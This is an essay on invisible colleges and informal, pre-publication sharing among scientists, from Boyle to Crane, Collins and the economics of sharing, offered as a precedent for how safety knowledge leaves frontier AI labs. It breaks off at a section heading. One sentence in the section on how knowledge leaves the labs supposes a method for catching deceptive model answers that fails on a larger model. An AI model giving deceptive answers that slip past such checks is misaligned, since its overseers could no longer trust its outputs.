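# Invisible colleges and informal scientific communication as a precedent for AI safety networks

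## What an invisible college is and why AI safety is compared to one

An invisible college is an informal group of researchers in one specialty who exchange results and drafts before publication. The members usually work at different institutions and have no charter, office or membership list. They keep in touch through letters, phone calls and visits, so they often learn of results long before other researchers in the field, who have to wait for journals to publish them.

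Historians and sociologists of science developed the idea of an invisible college to explain how a few well-connected scientists kept up with their field as its literature grew too large for anyone to read. The idea is relevant to AI safety, the field of research that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, because much of the relevant knowledge is held within the few companies that build the most capable models. Some of it reaches outside researchers through friends, former colleagues and private meetings long before a paper appears, and sometimes no paper ever does. Older fields had similar arrangements for decades, and some tried to change them.

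### From Boyle's letters to the sociology of science

In October 1646 the future chemist Robert Boyle, then nineteen, wrote from London to Isaac Marcombes, his former tutor in Geneva. Boyle said he was studying natural philosophy, mechanics and farming on the principles of a new "philosophical college" that valued knowledge only for its use. He told Marcombes that bringing good books and recipes on these subjects to England would make him very welcome to "our invisible college". Boyle mentioned the college again in February 1647, to a Cambridge fellow named Francis Tallents, and in May 1647, to Samuel Hartlib, a London correspondent who passed news of inventions around Europe. These three letters are the main documentary evidence for the college.

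Historians have never settled who belonged to the Invisible College. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Birch took it to be the club of physicians and natural philosophers that had met weekly in London since 1645 and later helped to found the Royal Society. Most scholars now doubt this, and several think it was instead a circle around Benjamin Worsley, who was then experimenting with making saltpetre. Webster (1974), in *New Light on the Invisible College*, placed the college in 1646, at the start of a series of informal groups that ended with the Royal Society in 1660. He also remarked that people had come to apply the name "almost indiscriminately" to any informal group of scientists.

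Boyle's letters clearly show how much membership depended on meeting in person. In London he had the company of the college, but at Stalbridge, his manor in Dorset, he complained to his sister that he lived far "from the very by-paths of intelligence".

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, revived the phrase "invisible college" in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Robert K. Merton and Eugene Garfield, in their 1986 foreword to the enlarged edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, credit him with adopting and extending Boyle's term. Price started from the growth of science. He wrote in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965) that its literature and manpower had doubled every ten to fifteen years since Newton's time. With that much growth, a scientist could not stay at the front of a specialty by reading.

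On Price's account, such scientists formed groups of at most a hundred or so, the largest number that personal relationships can handle. Harvey (2012) reproduces the central passage in *Social Research Glossary*. The members mailed one another preprints and even "pre-preprints" about results they had not yet obtained. They travelled a circuit of research centres and summer schools, and within a few years the important people had all worked with one another. Membership brought prestige, and Price thought that members owed their allegiance to the group before the institution that paid them.

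Citation patterns gave some support to the figure of a hundred. Price reported in 1965 that recent papers cite one another in clumps, that a typical clump is the work of about 100 authors, "give or take a factor of two", and that these authors can often be identified with the field's invisible college. Citations alone don't establish that last point, because two chemists can cite each other for twenty years without ever being in contact.

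Price knew that somebody had to check, and he invited several researchers who were starting work on such questions, including the sociologist Diana Crane, to a small conference in his office at Yale. Crane recalled in *How Scientists Communicate* (1989) that the group first studied whether scientists in a specialty talked to one another about their research or simply read each other's work. For her book *Invisible Colleges* (1972), she surveyed mathematicians and rural sociologists and concluded that they did talk to one another. She also redefined an invisible college as "a communication network of a subgroup of researchers within a research ...".

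Price defined an invisible college as the elite of a specialty, with a rough limit on its size and a clear line between members and non-members. Crane started with the whole research area, which contains many small groups of collaborators, such as a professor with present and former students. She defined the college as the network of productive scientists who link those groups. Its leaders recruit newcomers and bring in ideas from neighbouring areas, and it grows and fades with the research problem that holds it together. Crane distinguished it from a "school", a closed group of followers around one thinker, which she likened to a religious sect.

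The choice of definition matters a good deal for outsiders. If Price was right, a researcher who is not among the hundred hears nothing until publication. On Crane's account, a junior researcher may hear the news second-hand through a well-connected supervisor, and the people who don't hear it are those with no tie to any of the linked groups.

Scholars disagree about how well the idea has held up. Merton and Garfield wrote that the early studies had largely confirmed Price's conception, and noted about 300 later articles and monographs on it. Crane was more guarded about her own book, calling its model "highly speculative" and its data "very limited", though she believed that most later work had supported it. Harvey objects that researchers became good at locating these groups but never explained how they arise or enforce their norms. He also finds the reasoning circular, because it makes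 colleges necessary for rapid growth and then expects one in every science that grows rapidly. Finally, he points to an easily overlooked assumption that whatever circulates among the members counts as knowledge, although a draft can circulate throughout a field and still be wrong.

### Channels, preprints, lead time and tacit knowledge

Formal channels are journals, books and published proceedings, which are open to anyone with a library and leave a record. Informal channels are the ways researchers share knowledge outside publication, such as conversation, letters, shared drafts and closed meetings. For example, a zoologist may hear over lunch that a staining method fails on a certain tissue, and the failure may never appear in print. Researchers were already studying such exchanges by the early 1960s, when Menzel reported in *Planned and Unplanned Scientific Communication* on interviews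 with biochemists, chemists and zoologists at one American university.

A preprint is a manuscript that circulates before a journal or conference publishes it. By 1974 laboratories were mailing preprints in bulk, and Price concluded in *Society's Needs in Scientific and Technical Information* that scientists at the research front no longer used journals for fast communication, and that journals now served only to keep the record.

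Lead time is how much earlier an insider learns a result than someone who waits for publication. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes a Canadian defence laboratory that first operated a new kind of high-pressure gas laser early in 1968. The work stayed secret until the laboratory announced the device early in 1970, so anyone with access had a lead of about two years. This delay came from a government rule, whereas the delay in Price's colleges came from slow journals and close friendships.

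Tacit knowledge is skill that written accounts do not convey and that people learn mainly through personal contact. Collins illustrates it with school algebra. A person may remember the week a teacher taught him to solve equations with rules such as "change side change sign", but he cannot name the week he learned to use symbols, which he must be able to do to apply those rules. Collins held that all knowledge, even in the purest science, has a tacit component. If so, outsiders can remain at a disadvantage even when prompt publication eliminates lead time.

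A gatekeeper is someone who decides who joins a network, or someone who brings outside knowledge into an organisation. Price acted as a gatekeeper when he chose whom to invite to his office at Yale.

### How safety knowledge leaves the companies

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their safety researchers can study models before release, look at training records and see which experiments failed. They publish some of what they learn, often after prepublication review, in which the employer checks a paper before allowing its release. Other findings remain restricted research, which the company withholds from open publication for commercial or security reasons. Meanwhile, researchers also share what they learn informally. A lab researcher might tell a former colleague, now at a university, that a method for catching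 deceptive answers stopped working on a larger model, which could spare her months of fruitless work. A shared draft includes the full argument and the numbers, so it is more informative than a conversation, but the author sends it only to the few readers whose comments they want.

At closed workshops, a lab's staff can describe unfinished work to a few dozen people at once, and whoever writes the invitations decides who attends. Joint projects reach the fewest people but teach them the most. An outsider who spends two months on an experiment with a lab's own staff learns the results and also picks up tacit knowledge, such as which settings matter, what a suspicious output looks like, and when to distrust a good score. Some outsiders work under a contract, such as embedded evaluators, who assess a frontier lab from inside under an agreement that governs what may be published. The other routes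 depend mostly on personal acquaintance.

All this looks much like the traffic that Price described, which is why the comparison is made. But Price's scientists put their group before their employer and meant to publish eventually. A company researcher owes the employer confidentiality and may never publish, in which case the lead time has no fixed end. In that respect, a frontier lab is more like the Canadian laser laboratory than a circle of university physicists. Price wrote that a company or nation that keeps a finding to itself gives up the rest of the world's help in validating it and building on it. The loss of validation is serious in safety work, where outsiders need some way to know whether a developer's assurances are true.

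### Three claims and the evidence that bears on them

Anyone who wants to draw lessons for AI safety from the older networks has to rely on three claims:

1. Insiders learn of results sooner than outsiders and gain by it.
2. Networks shut outsiders out for reasons other than merit.
3. Past fields found remedies that worked.

Surveys and interviews can easily establish that insiders learn of results sooner, by asking people when and from whom they first heard of a result. But Crane conceded that scientists may over-report their contacts with prestigious colleagues, and Collins repeats a theoretical physicist's remark that many people forget within six months who gave them an idea. Questionnaires also miss tacit knowledge almost entirely, because respondents cannot list what they have never put into words.

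Whether insiders benefit from hearing news early is much harder to show. Price estimated that roughly the square root of a field's authors produce about half of its literature. In a field of 10,000 authors, that is 100 people, about the size of one of his colleges. If the prolific and the well-connected are largely the same people, their success could come from talent or money as easily as from hearing things first. Theory can explain how early news would help, but not how much. The best test is a natural experiment, in which an event the researchers did not choose, such as a war or a new law, suddenly changes who has access to what. One can then compare the work of those whose access changed with that of those whose access did not.

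The same overlap complicates the claim about exclusion. Zaltman (1974), in *A note on an international invisible college for information exchange*, identified an international elite in high-energy physics whose members were in frequent contact and whom the profession rated as doing the most important work. On that evidence alone, merit might explain who was in. McCloskey (1991), in *Invisible Colleges and Economics*, glossed Price's term as "the old-boy network of Big Science", which suggests a different explanation, but the phrase is an essayist's description rather than a measurement. Homophily, the tendency of people to form ties with others like themselves, can also produce exclusion on its own, without bad intent. Network studies can test for this by comparing the ties of researchers with similar records who differ in sex, country or employer. These comparisons are limited because the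 citations and prizes in those records may partly reflect the connections that researchers are trying to separate from merit.

The evidence on remedies comes from a government trial of preprint exchange in biology, which ran from 1961 to 1967, and from case histories of high-energy physics, off-the-record scientific meetings, and cryptography, where secret and open communities worked side by side. A trial can show whether wider circulation is practical and who resists it, but it cannot show that science improved as a result unless it includes a comparison group. A case history can follow a remedy from proposal to effects, but so much else changes along the way that some effects may be wrongly attributed to the remedy.

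Most of these cases involve people who were free to share and chose with whom. Studies of company research are closer to the situation of a frontier lab, because they examine employers who profit from withholding knowledge but still share some of it. But these studies don't show who receives a lab's drafts today, who gets into its workshops or what its contracts with evaluators allow. Learning that requires evidence from the AI safety networks themselves, which leave few public records.

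## Theories of why informal networks help members and leave others behind

Private circles should hardly exist in a science that follows the norms Robert K. Merton described in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). He thought scientists held one another to four norms: universalism, communism, disinterestedness and organised scepticism. By "communism" he meant that discoveries belong to the whole scientific community, and that the discoverer keeps only a claim to recognition. Secrecy violates this norm even when nobody profits from it. Merton's example was Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself. Aldous Huxley admired Cavendish but thought him selfish. Universalism means that scientists should judge a claim without regard to who makes it, and should open careers to anyone with the ability. Charles II reproved the Royal Society for wanting to keep out John Graunt,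 a tradesman who worked on "political arithmetic", and told it to admit any more such tradesmen it could find.

The norm of common ownership explains why scientists publish. Merton wrote in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) that scientists make a discovery their own by giving it away, because colleagues can only credit work they know about. In the seventeenth century Henry Oldenburg, who edited the Royal Society's journal, used this bargain to persuade secretive researchers to publish. But the norm doesn't explain why anyone would show a result to a few colleagues months earlier, since the credit comes with publication and one of those colleagues might publish first.

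### Credit that attracts more credit

Merton also thought that scientists hand out recognition unevenly. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) he gave the name "Matthew effect", after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, to the tendency of eminent scientists to get a great deal of credit for work that would earn an unknown very little. Much of his evidence came from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who said that they themselves had benefited. (Merton later admitted that he had used so much of her material that she should have been a co-author.)

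The geneticists Richard Lewontin and J. L. Hubby worked together on two papers, which they published back to back, taking turns as first author. Other researchers cited the paper with Lewontin's name first about 525 times and the other about 310 times. Lewontin and Hubby attributed the difference to Lewontin's being better known, but fame may not be the whole explanation, since one paper described a method and the other applied it.

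Uneven credit matters because recognition brings money, time and able colleagues, which help a scientist produce the next result. Merton called this process cumulative advantage. One advantage he listed was a position in the communication network that brings early news from the research front. Recognition also affects how quickly others notice a scientist's own work. Merton cites Stephen Cole's finding that physicists took up papers by well-known colleagues sooner than papers of similar quality by others. Little-known physicists did better if they worked in a top department. Cole's comparison is rough because he judged quality by later citations, which fame may also have raised.

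If advantage accumulates, the records of scientists of the same generation should become more unequal as they age. One study of chemists and biochemists found that this happened with publication counts but not with citation rates. Merton did not expect the gap to widen forever, because talented juniors leave to make their own names apart from their teachers, and poorer universities can compete in one field by putting all their money into it.

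### Why rivals share before they publish

In *Toward a new economics of science* (Dasgupta and David, 1994), the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David offered an explanation of early sharing that does not depend on scientists being generous. David restated the argument in *Communication Norms and the Collective Cognitive Performance of 'Invisible Colleges'* (David, 1997).

Two researchers are racing to solve a problem that has two halves, and each has solved a different half. Whoever first submits the full solution gets all the credit. If both share, both can start writing immediately and each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one shares, the other has both halves and writes the paper alone. If neither shares, each still has to solve the missing half, and a third researcher may beat them both. Each does better by withholding, whatever the other does, so in a single encounter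 both withhold and end up worse off than if both had shared. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Two researchers can each do better by sharing than by cheating if they expect to meet again and remember how the other behaved. In an invented example, the credit for a paper is worth 1, mutual sharing gives each researcher 0.5, and a successful cheat gets 1. Mutual withholding gives each 0.3, because a third party sometimes publishes first. After being cheated once, a researcher never shares with the cheat again. If there is an even chance after each project that the pair will face another, a researcher who always shares can expect a total of 1, and one who cheats straight away can expect 1.3. If the chance is three in four, the totals are 2 for sharing and 1.9 for cheating. Colleagues in a small specialty can count on meeting again that often, but strangers at a conference usually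 can't.

In a larger group, a member can also cheat by trading what the group has told her to outsiders for their news, then keeping the best of that news to herself. David calls this double-dealing. The penalty is exclusion from the group she betrayed and from any other group that hears about it. Exclusion from a large group hurts more because few people are left to work with, but leaks from a large group are hard to trace. David thinks small groups have the advantage overall, because their leaks are easier to trace and clear proof of a betrayal will ruin the cheat's reputation elsewhere too. Merton's norm still matters in his account, since people who start out expecting others to share are more likely to form such groups. Engineers at competing firms trade know-how on similar terms, with their employers' tacit consent.

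To join, a newcomer has to offer either useful material or a believable promise of help later. David therefore expects beginners to trade mainly with people of about their own standing. This can leave a researcher out even if nobody wishes her ill. Because she hears things late, she has little to offer, which gives others little reason to tell her things sooner.

### How a closed group settles on a wrong answer

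Sharing spreads opinions as well as results, and David built a model of how a college comes to agree. Each researcher is a point in a network, connected to a fixed set of neighbours, and considers a scientific statement either reliable or unreliable. At random moments, a researcher asks her neighbours for their opinions and adopts one with probability equal to the share of neighbours who hold it. If two of her three neighbours consider the statement reliable, she adopts that view with probability two-thirds. This is equivalent to copying one neighbour picked at random, and probability theorists call it the voter model.

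David gives a reason why an ambitious scientist might go along with her colleagues. Being right alone brings the most glory, followed by being right with the crowd, being wrong with the crowd, and being wrong alone. Suppose these are worth 10, 7, 4 and 0. A researcher sees that three-quarters of her colleagues accept a claim and takes that as the chance that the field will end up accepting it. Agreeing with them is worth 6.25 on average (three-quarters of 7 plus a quarter of 4), while dissenting is worth only 2.5, so she conforms. Granovetter describes a similar pattern in a study by Becker, who found that well-connected public health officials led in adopting safe new programmes but left risky ones to marginal colleagues. Becker thought the well-connected officials were protecting their reputations.

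Three results follow for the simple networks that David starts with, in which everyone has the same number of neighbours:

1. Once everyone agrees, nobody can change their mind, because anyone who asks hears only one opinion.
2. A group of fixed membership always reaches such agreement in the end.
3. The chance that a given opinion wins equals the share of members who held it at the start.

If 30 of 100 members begin with the correct view, the group has a 30 per cent chance of ending up unanimously right and a 70 per cent chance of ending up unanimously wrong, because the copying rule gives correct views no advantage. In a more realistic network, where some people have many more neighbours than others, the opinions of well-connected members have more influence on the outcome.

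David thinks scientists learn from experiments as well as by copying each other. Experiments keep contradicting false statements, so now and then somebody will report a result that doesn't fit. In a compact group whose members all consult one another, her doubt probably won't survive long enough to spread. Newcomers help, and if people with varied opinions join faster than members consult each other, the group may never become unanimous. David also expects dissent to last better where researchers belong to many different circles, because people in a minority can support one another. However, the mathematics behind that last point strictly applies only to networks of unlimited size, and in a finite network, copying alone still ends in agreement.

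A second calculation deals with members who never share anything. An idea cannot spread through the whole network if the proportion of open members is below a critical threshold. Nobody knows the threshold in advance, so David suggests that a college test recruits for their willingness to share as a precaution. He also defends universalism, because admitting only similar people makes a network more compact and extinguishes dissent faster. These two recommendations can conflict, because the easiest way to find out whether a recruit shares is to ask someone who has worked with her, which favours people the members already know.

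David calls the model a caricature and did not fit it to data from any real college. It shows that sensible people who talk only to each other can agree on something false, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### News from acquaintances

Granovetter (1973), in *The Strength of Weak Ties*, argued that acquaintances carry news between groups better than close friends do. He defined the strength of a tie by the time two people spend on it, its emotional intensity, how much they confide in each other and what they do for each other. If Ana is close to both Ben and Carla, Ben and Carla will probably get to know each other. A close tie between Ana and Ben is therefore unlikely to be the only link between two groups, because Ana's other close friends will probably know Ben too. When two groups have only one link, it is nearly always a weak tie. A rumour that people tell only to close friends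 keeps coming back to those who have already heard it.

Granovetter had some evidence for the first step. In 90 per cent of 651 charts of who chose whom as a friend, cases where two friends of one person did not choose each other were rarer than chance would produce. But Watts, in *Weak Ties and the Origins of Network Science*, points out that Granovetter's paper is almost entirely qualitative, with only a handful of statistics.

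In a sequel to *The Strength of Weak Ties*, Granovetter (1983) reviewed evidence that came largely from people looking for jobs. In his own study, 27.8 per cent of professional, technical and managerial workers had heard of their new job through someone they rarely saw, and 16.7 per cent through someone they saw often. The rest fell in between. Lin, Ensel and Vaughn found that weak ties led to better jobs only when they reached somebody of high standing. Granovetter concluded that only weak ties to a different circle have special value. If so, one acquaintance inside an invisible college should be worth more to a scientist outside it than twenty acquaintances who are also outside. Granovetter also conceded that close friends try harder to help. An acquaintance might mention that a method works, but probably won't spend two months showing someone how to use it.

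This argument conflicts with David's when a member tells an acquaintance outside the group about a colleague's draft. That member is a bridge in Granovetter's terms, but may well be a double-dealer in David's. Strictly punishing leaks protects sharing among members but cuts off the outsiders who relied on those leaks.

### How delays add up

An example with invented numbers shows how much waiting for publication can slow research. A field has to produce a series of results, each of which builds on the last and takes a new team six months. Teams inside a network share each result the day they get it. Outside teams learn of each other's results only from journals, nine months after the work is finished. Both groups start from the same earlier result, which the network hears about at once and the outsiders read nine months later. After that, the network publishes nothing.

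| Results completed | Network finishes | Outsiders finish | Outsiders' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | month 6 | month 15 | 9 months |
| 3 | month 18 | month 45 | 27 months |
| 5 | month 30 | month 75 | 45 months |

When each result depends on the one before it, every step adds another wait. If the five results don't depend on one another, five outside teams can start on them as soon as the first paper appears. They finish in month 15, and the network's teams, also working in parallel, finish in month 6, so the delay is 9 months instead of 45. In mixed cases, the delay depends on the longest chain of dependent results. If three results must be done in sequence and the other two can be done independently, the outsiders end up 27 months behind.

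The long delays also depend on the network not publishing its results. If it published each result nine months after finishing it, outsiders could build on those papers and would never be more than nine months behind, but they would never be first. An outside team that read the network's first result in month 15 would finish the second in month 21, just as the network's own paper on it came out. Publication would stop the gap from growing, but the insiders would still get the credit, which on Merton's account helps fund the next project. When a frontier lab permanently withholds results, outsiders' delays are closer to those in the table.

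### Efficient groups or cliques

Closed groups may be an efficient way to share unfinished work, or they may be cliques that protect their members' lead. Members should get news early and produce a lot of work under either theory, so those facts can't distinguish the two.

Admissions are better evidence of whether a group is an efficient exchange or a clique. A group that exists to exchange useful work should take anyone who has something to offer, so researchers with equal records should have equal chances whatever their sex, country or former university, whereas a clique would take these things into account. But a group that relies on catching cheats also has good reason to prefer former colleagues, because it can check their conduct, so favouring them doesn't prove that it is a clique. A better test is whether the group admits a stranger once she has proved able and discreet, as an efficient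 group would.

When outsiders suddenly gain access to early results, the effect on their work should also help show why they had been left out. Their work should soon improve if the group had been keeping out able people, but change little if the members were simply the people who could make the most of those results.

Opening a group may also change how much its members share. David argues that members share because they can detect and punish cheats. If he is right, and somebody began sending every draft to the whole field, members should withhold drafts or find a more private channel. If they kept sharing drafts as before, the group did not need to be closed for sharing to work.

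Finally, an efficient group should be right at least as often as the rest of its field. If David's worry is justified, closed groups should hold on to their mistakes for longer, and corrections should come mostly from newcomers and people at the edge.

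## Surveys and fieldwork on who knew what, and when

Theories of early sharing assume that some researchers hear of results well before others. In the 1960s, several social scientists tried to measure this by asking scientists whom they talked to and which results they had known about before publication. In the early 1970s, Harry Collins instead visited laboratories that were all trying to build the same type of laser.

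### Crane's rural sociologists and mathematicians

Diana Crane first studied rural sociologists who had published on how new farming methods spread. For *Social Structure in a Group of Scientists* (1969), she sent them a postal questionnaire. She counted several kinds of tie, including informal contact, thesis supervision and joint papers. She reasoned that the researchers formed a social group if they had more ties with one another than with outsiders, and if some were more involved in the group than others.

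They did not meet the first condition. Respondents named outsiders, people who had never published on the problem, about as often as people who had (51 per cent against 49), but they rarely agreed on which outsiders to name. According to *Diana Crane – Testing the 'Invisible College' Hypothesis* (2011), a summary on the Science and Society blog, only one outsider received more than ten mentions, so no outside group could have had as much influence as the leading insiders.

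For the second condition, Crane sorted 147 researchers by how much they had published on the problem and whether they still worked on it.

| Group | Papers on the problem | Still working on it | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High producers | more than 10 | yes | 8 |
| Medium producers | 4 to 10 | yes | 11 |
| Aspirants | fewer than 4 | yes | 33 |
| Defectors | 4 to 10 | no | 9 |
| Transients | fewer than 4 | no | 86 |

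Crane then looked for indirect ties with a method that James Coleman had developed. It starts from a matrix with a 1 wherever the person in the row named the person in the column. Multiplying the matrix by itself shows who can reach whom in two steps, and multiplying again gives three steps. For example, a transient who named only her old supervisor is two steps from everybody the supervisor named. Crane found that ties to one or more of the eight high producers brought less productive researchers into a large network. The eight, about 5 per cent of the total, were at its centre.

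This fits Price's closed elite less well than Crane's idea that juniors hear news second-hand. However, a chain of names shows only a route that news could have taken. A result might have stopped at the first person, or taken a year to get past her. Missing replies also distort such a map, because it leaves out everyone whom a researcher would have named had she returned the form, even though others can still name her.

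Crane's book *Invisible Colleges* covered 102 authors in the mathematics of finite groups and 221 in rural sociology, according to a summary that Harvey reproduces. She concluded that a scientist's position in the network affected how much existing research he knew about and how quickly he got information.

Newcomers could enter the rural sociologists' field, since anyone who published on the problem counted as part of it, but 95 of the 147 had stopped working on it. Some may have felt unwelcome, and others may have become bored or run out of money. In a history of this research, Valente writes that rural sociologists had lost interest by the late 1960s, because farmers were already producing too much for anyone to want to support the research and most of the interesting questions seemed settled. According to the 2011 summary, most students of high producers became high producers too. There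 were only eight high producers, so this describes very few people, but it suggests that studying under one of them was a good way into the centre.

### From the first talk to the printed article

Crane asked who talked to whom, and William Garvey and Belver Griffith, who ran a project on scientific communication for the American Psychological Association, also asked when. *The structure, objectives, and findings of a study of scientific information exchange* (Garvey and Griffith, 1964) described sixteen studies of how psychologists produce, pass on, store and use information. In a later chapter of Montgomery's *The Foundations of Access to Knowledge*, Garvey and Griffith reported that psychologists submitted an article six to nine months before it appeared. By then, authors had presented the contents of half of the sampled articles in at least one talk, and of 40 per cent in at least one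 written report. The researchers also compared technical reports with journal articles on the same work, and judged a third of the reports more useful for repeating or extending it.

Garvey, Lin and Nelson (1970) extended this work to other fields in *Communication in the Physical and the Social Sciences*, as part of a series of surveys covering more than 30,000 scientists. The physical sciences they studied included geophysics, meteorology and optics, and the social sciences were sociology, education and geography. They thought psychology followed much the same pattern as the social sciences. The times below are medians.

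| | Physical sciences | Social sciences |
|---|---|---|
| From first informal report to journal publication | 16 months | 28 months |
| From last informal report to journal publication | 9 months | 15 months |
| From starting the manuscript to submitting it | 4 months | 7 months |
| Authors who reported the work informally before publication | 83 per cent | 72 per cent |
| Researchers in the same area who knew the main content before publication | 84 per cent | 70 per cent |

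(A later passage in the same paper gives 26 months instead of 28.)

In both groups the research took about a year, and authors started writing some two months after finishing it. They usually stopped giving talks about the work once they began writing, so anyone who had missed the talks had no public way to learn the result until the journal came out. An insider therefore typically knew the result 9 to 16 months before publication in the physical sciences and 15 to 28 months before in the social sciences, depending on whether he had heard the last report or the first. Rejection by another journal added about four months to the wait in the physical sciences and eight in the social sciences.

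Over half of the authors distributed preprints, mainly to colleagues working on the same subject. More than a quarter of those who did so were answering requests from people who knew their earlier work and wanted to see whatever came next. Fewer than one author in twelve routinely used an organised exchange group. One in five authors made substantive changes, such as reanalysing data, because of comments on early talks or reports.

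The authors themselves named the people surveyed for the last row of the table, and they couldn't name researchers they didn't know were working on the same problem. The 84 and 70 per cent are therefore figures for people the author already regarded as part of the field. When Garvey, Lin and Nelson took a random sample of people attending sessions at national meetings, they found that few had learned much from earlier talks or reports of the work. Those who did know about it in advance mostly knew the author and had heard that the research was under way.

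Garvey and Griffith tried to shorten the wait for publication and reached many researchers whom earlier reports had missed. They printed the titles of manuscripts accepted by four psychology journals with long backlogs, with an address for each author, nine to twelve months before the articles were due to appear. Inquiries reached 91 per cent of the authors, who received four each on average. Among the people who wrote in, 87 per cent had first learned of the work from the list, and only 4 per cent had heard or read any earlier report of it, although 70 per cent of the authors had reported their main findings before the journal accepted their manuscripts.

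Most of the people who wrote in were not established in the field. Nearly a quarter were studying for a higher degree, only four in ten had done research in the area, and about one in ten had published an article on it. Their figure of 4 per cent is probably too low for the field as a whole, since someone who already had the draft had no reason to ask for it. The authors' own lists, in turn, make 70 per cent too high. The true figure for psychology probably lies in the wide range between the two.

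Three-quarters of those who asked for a manuscript got one, which is evidence against the idea that authors were deliberately keeping outsiders away. But a journal had already accepted these papers, so the authors had little reason to fear that someone else would take the credit. Over half of the readers had contacted the author again or planned to, for instance to ask for future reports or to get a reaction to their own work. Garvey and Griffith thought many of them were trying to join the informal network.

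The two men also proposed that journal articles were no longer essential for spreading findings among researchers, and that information specialists should accept this unless overwhelming evidence disproved it within five years. Their own experiment casts doubt on this view, because most of the people who wrote in had heard nothing until they read about it in a journal. Psychologists also went on publishing. *A comparison of two major scientific information exchange processes in psychology* (Garvey, Gottfredson and Simmons, 1984) found that the amount of information they presented at the association's conventions or published in core journals doubled between 1962 and 1976.

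### Twelve laboratories and one laser

In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, the TEA laser, a high-pressure gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced early in 1970. Five were university departments and two belonged to the government. Collins found them by asking each one who else was working on the device. Other methods found fewer. A questionnaire that he sent to every physics department in the country as a check located three of the seven, research grant applications led him to four, and a search for papers citing the original articles led him to one.

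Most of the British scientists first heard of the TEA laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. The first full article appeared that June, after a journal had rejected an earlier one as not particularly interesting. Collins met no one who had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, although several people had tried. Apart from the Canadian originators, the laboratories in his study learned to build one by visiting or telephoning a laboratory that already had a working laser, or by exchanging staff with it. He mapped twelve such transfers between the British laboratories and five in North America, and in four of them someone went to work elsewhere for a period.

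The papers fell short partly because their authors left things out. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove that you have done something, and never enough to let anyone else do it. But candour would not have solved the problem, because the builders did not know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. Yet a British laboratory's laser worked with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one worked with lengths of aluminium banister rail. People twice told Collins that they had failed to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built the laser himself.

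A shared draft would have helped little with problems like these, and some of the laboratories did not want to help each other anyway. The most advanced British laboratory, a defence establishment that Collins calls Grimbledon, advised the others freely because it was so far ahead that it had little to fear from them, though it became harder to reach as enquiries increased. The other six rarely cooperated. Of the fifteen possible pairs among them, eight had not heard of each other's work on the laser, and nobody got in touch after Collins supplied the names. No laboratory refused a visit outright, but a host might show only part of the apparatus, or answer every question truthfully without volunteering anything.

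Nearly all the laboratories said they preferred to give information to people who could offer something in return, as David's theory of repeated exchange would predict. Six of the twelve transfers followed earlier exchanges of information, and five others depended on a direct or indirect acquaintance. In one of those five, a scientist had been best man at the wedding of someone in another department of the laboratory whose help he needed. Only one transfer began with a letter to strangers, and that relationship was fragile at first.

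Collins chose this case partly because tacit knowledge would be easy to see in it. The field was new, so few people had learned its skills as students, and its products were machines that either worked or didn't. He accepted that the case was atypical and that a laboratory might reinvent the device without help. Grimbledon and a French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with one version of it. His evidence is strongest for experimental work that depends on craft skill, and he offers only a philosophical argument for extending it to theory.

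### Famous names and arbitrary boundaries

Crane conceded a bias towards prestigious names, which could by itself produce her main result. If junior researchers list a famous colleague they have met once and leave out a friend down the corridor, highly productive scientists will look more central than they are. She replied that no equally good measure existed, and that a questionnaire probably picks up the most important influences. Collins doubted that it does. If Granovetter was right that weak ties carry news between groups, the contacts people forget may be the ones that brought them something new.

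Joint papers and thesis supervision provide a partial check because their records do not depend on anyone's memory. The high producers were prominent in these records too, so name-dropping alone is unlikely to explain their central position. But these records mostly capture close relationships. Reference lists are a poorer check. *Quantitative measures of communication in science* (1986) compared the influences on scientific papers with the works those papers cited, and found that very little of the influence appeared in the references.

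Chubin (1985) raised another objection in *Beyond Invisible Colleges*, warning that researchers construct the specialties they study and that "membership" in one may exist only because the researcher has defined it. He cites Nigel Gilbert and Steve Woolgar, who had asked what counts as a meaningful slice of the literature, given that specialties have no natural boundaries. In Crane's case, a "transient" with two papers on farm innovations might be a leading figure in a neighbouring subject. Her finding that people named outsiders half the time also depends on where she drew the boundary. If she had included the neighbouring subjects, many of those outsiders would have counted as insiders.

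Some researchers responded by counting a group as real only if they could show that its members communicated. Chubin preferred the term "research circles", meaning groups with no clear boundary or formal leaders, whose members need not all know one another. This avoids drawing an arbitrary line but makes it impossible to say what share of a field is outside. In 1989 Crane still thought that most later studies supported her, but she acknowledged that the early work had concentrated on how scientists communicated and had paid much less attention to what they said. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom had made the same complaint, among others, in his review of her book.

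### Hearing first and doing well

The surveys are more reliable on how early people heard about research than on who belonged to a specialty. An author usually knows when she gave a talk and when the journal printed her article, and neither date depends on how the surveyor defines the specialty. We can therefore be fairly confident that people who heard those talks in the 1960s learned of the work a year or more before it was printed, though nobody knows what proportion of each field they made up.

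The surveys cannot show whether hearing early made anyone more productive. Crane's high producers may have had many contacts because they had already published so much. Crane noted in 1989 that the early studies each looked at a field at a single point in time, so they cannot show which came first. Starting early could also explain both the contacts and the productivity. Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer (1969), in *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques*, examined 25 years of publications on one problem in sociology and found that about a third of the innovations dated from when only 5 per cent of the authors had published on it. Researchers who arrived at that stage had more left to discover and more time to become well known, regardless of who told them about new work.

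Garvey and Griffith came closer to a test with their list of accepted manuscripts, because the list changed who could hear of a result early. They counted requests and planned contacts, but did not compare the later research of people who received a manuscript with that of similar people who did not. Collins estimated that the laboratory struggling with its electrodes could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to another British group.

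## A government trial of preprint exchange in biology, 1961 to 1967

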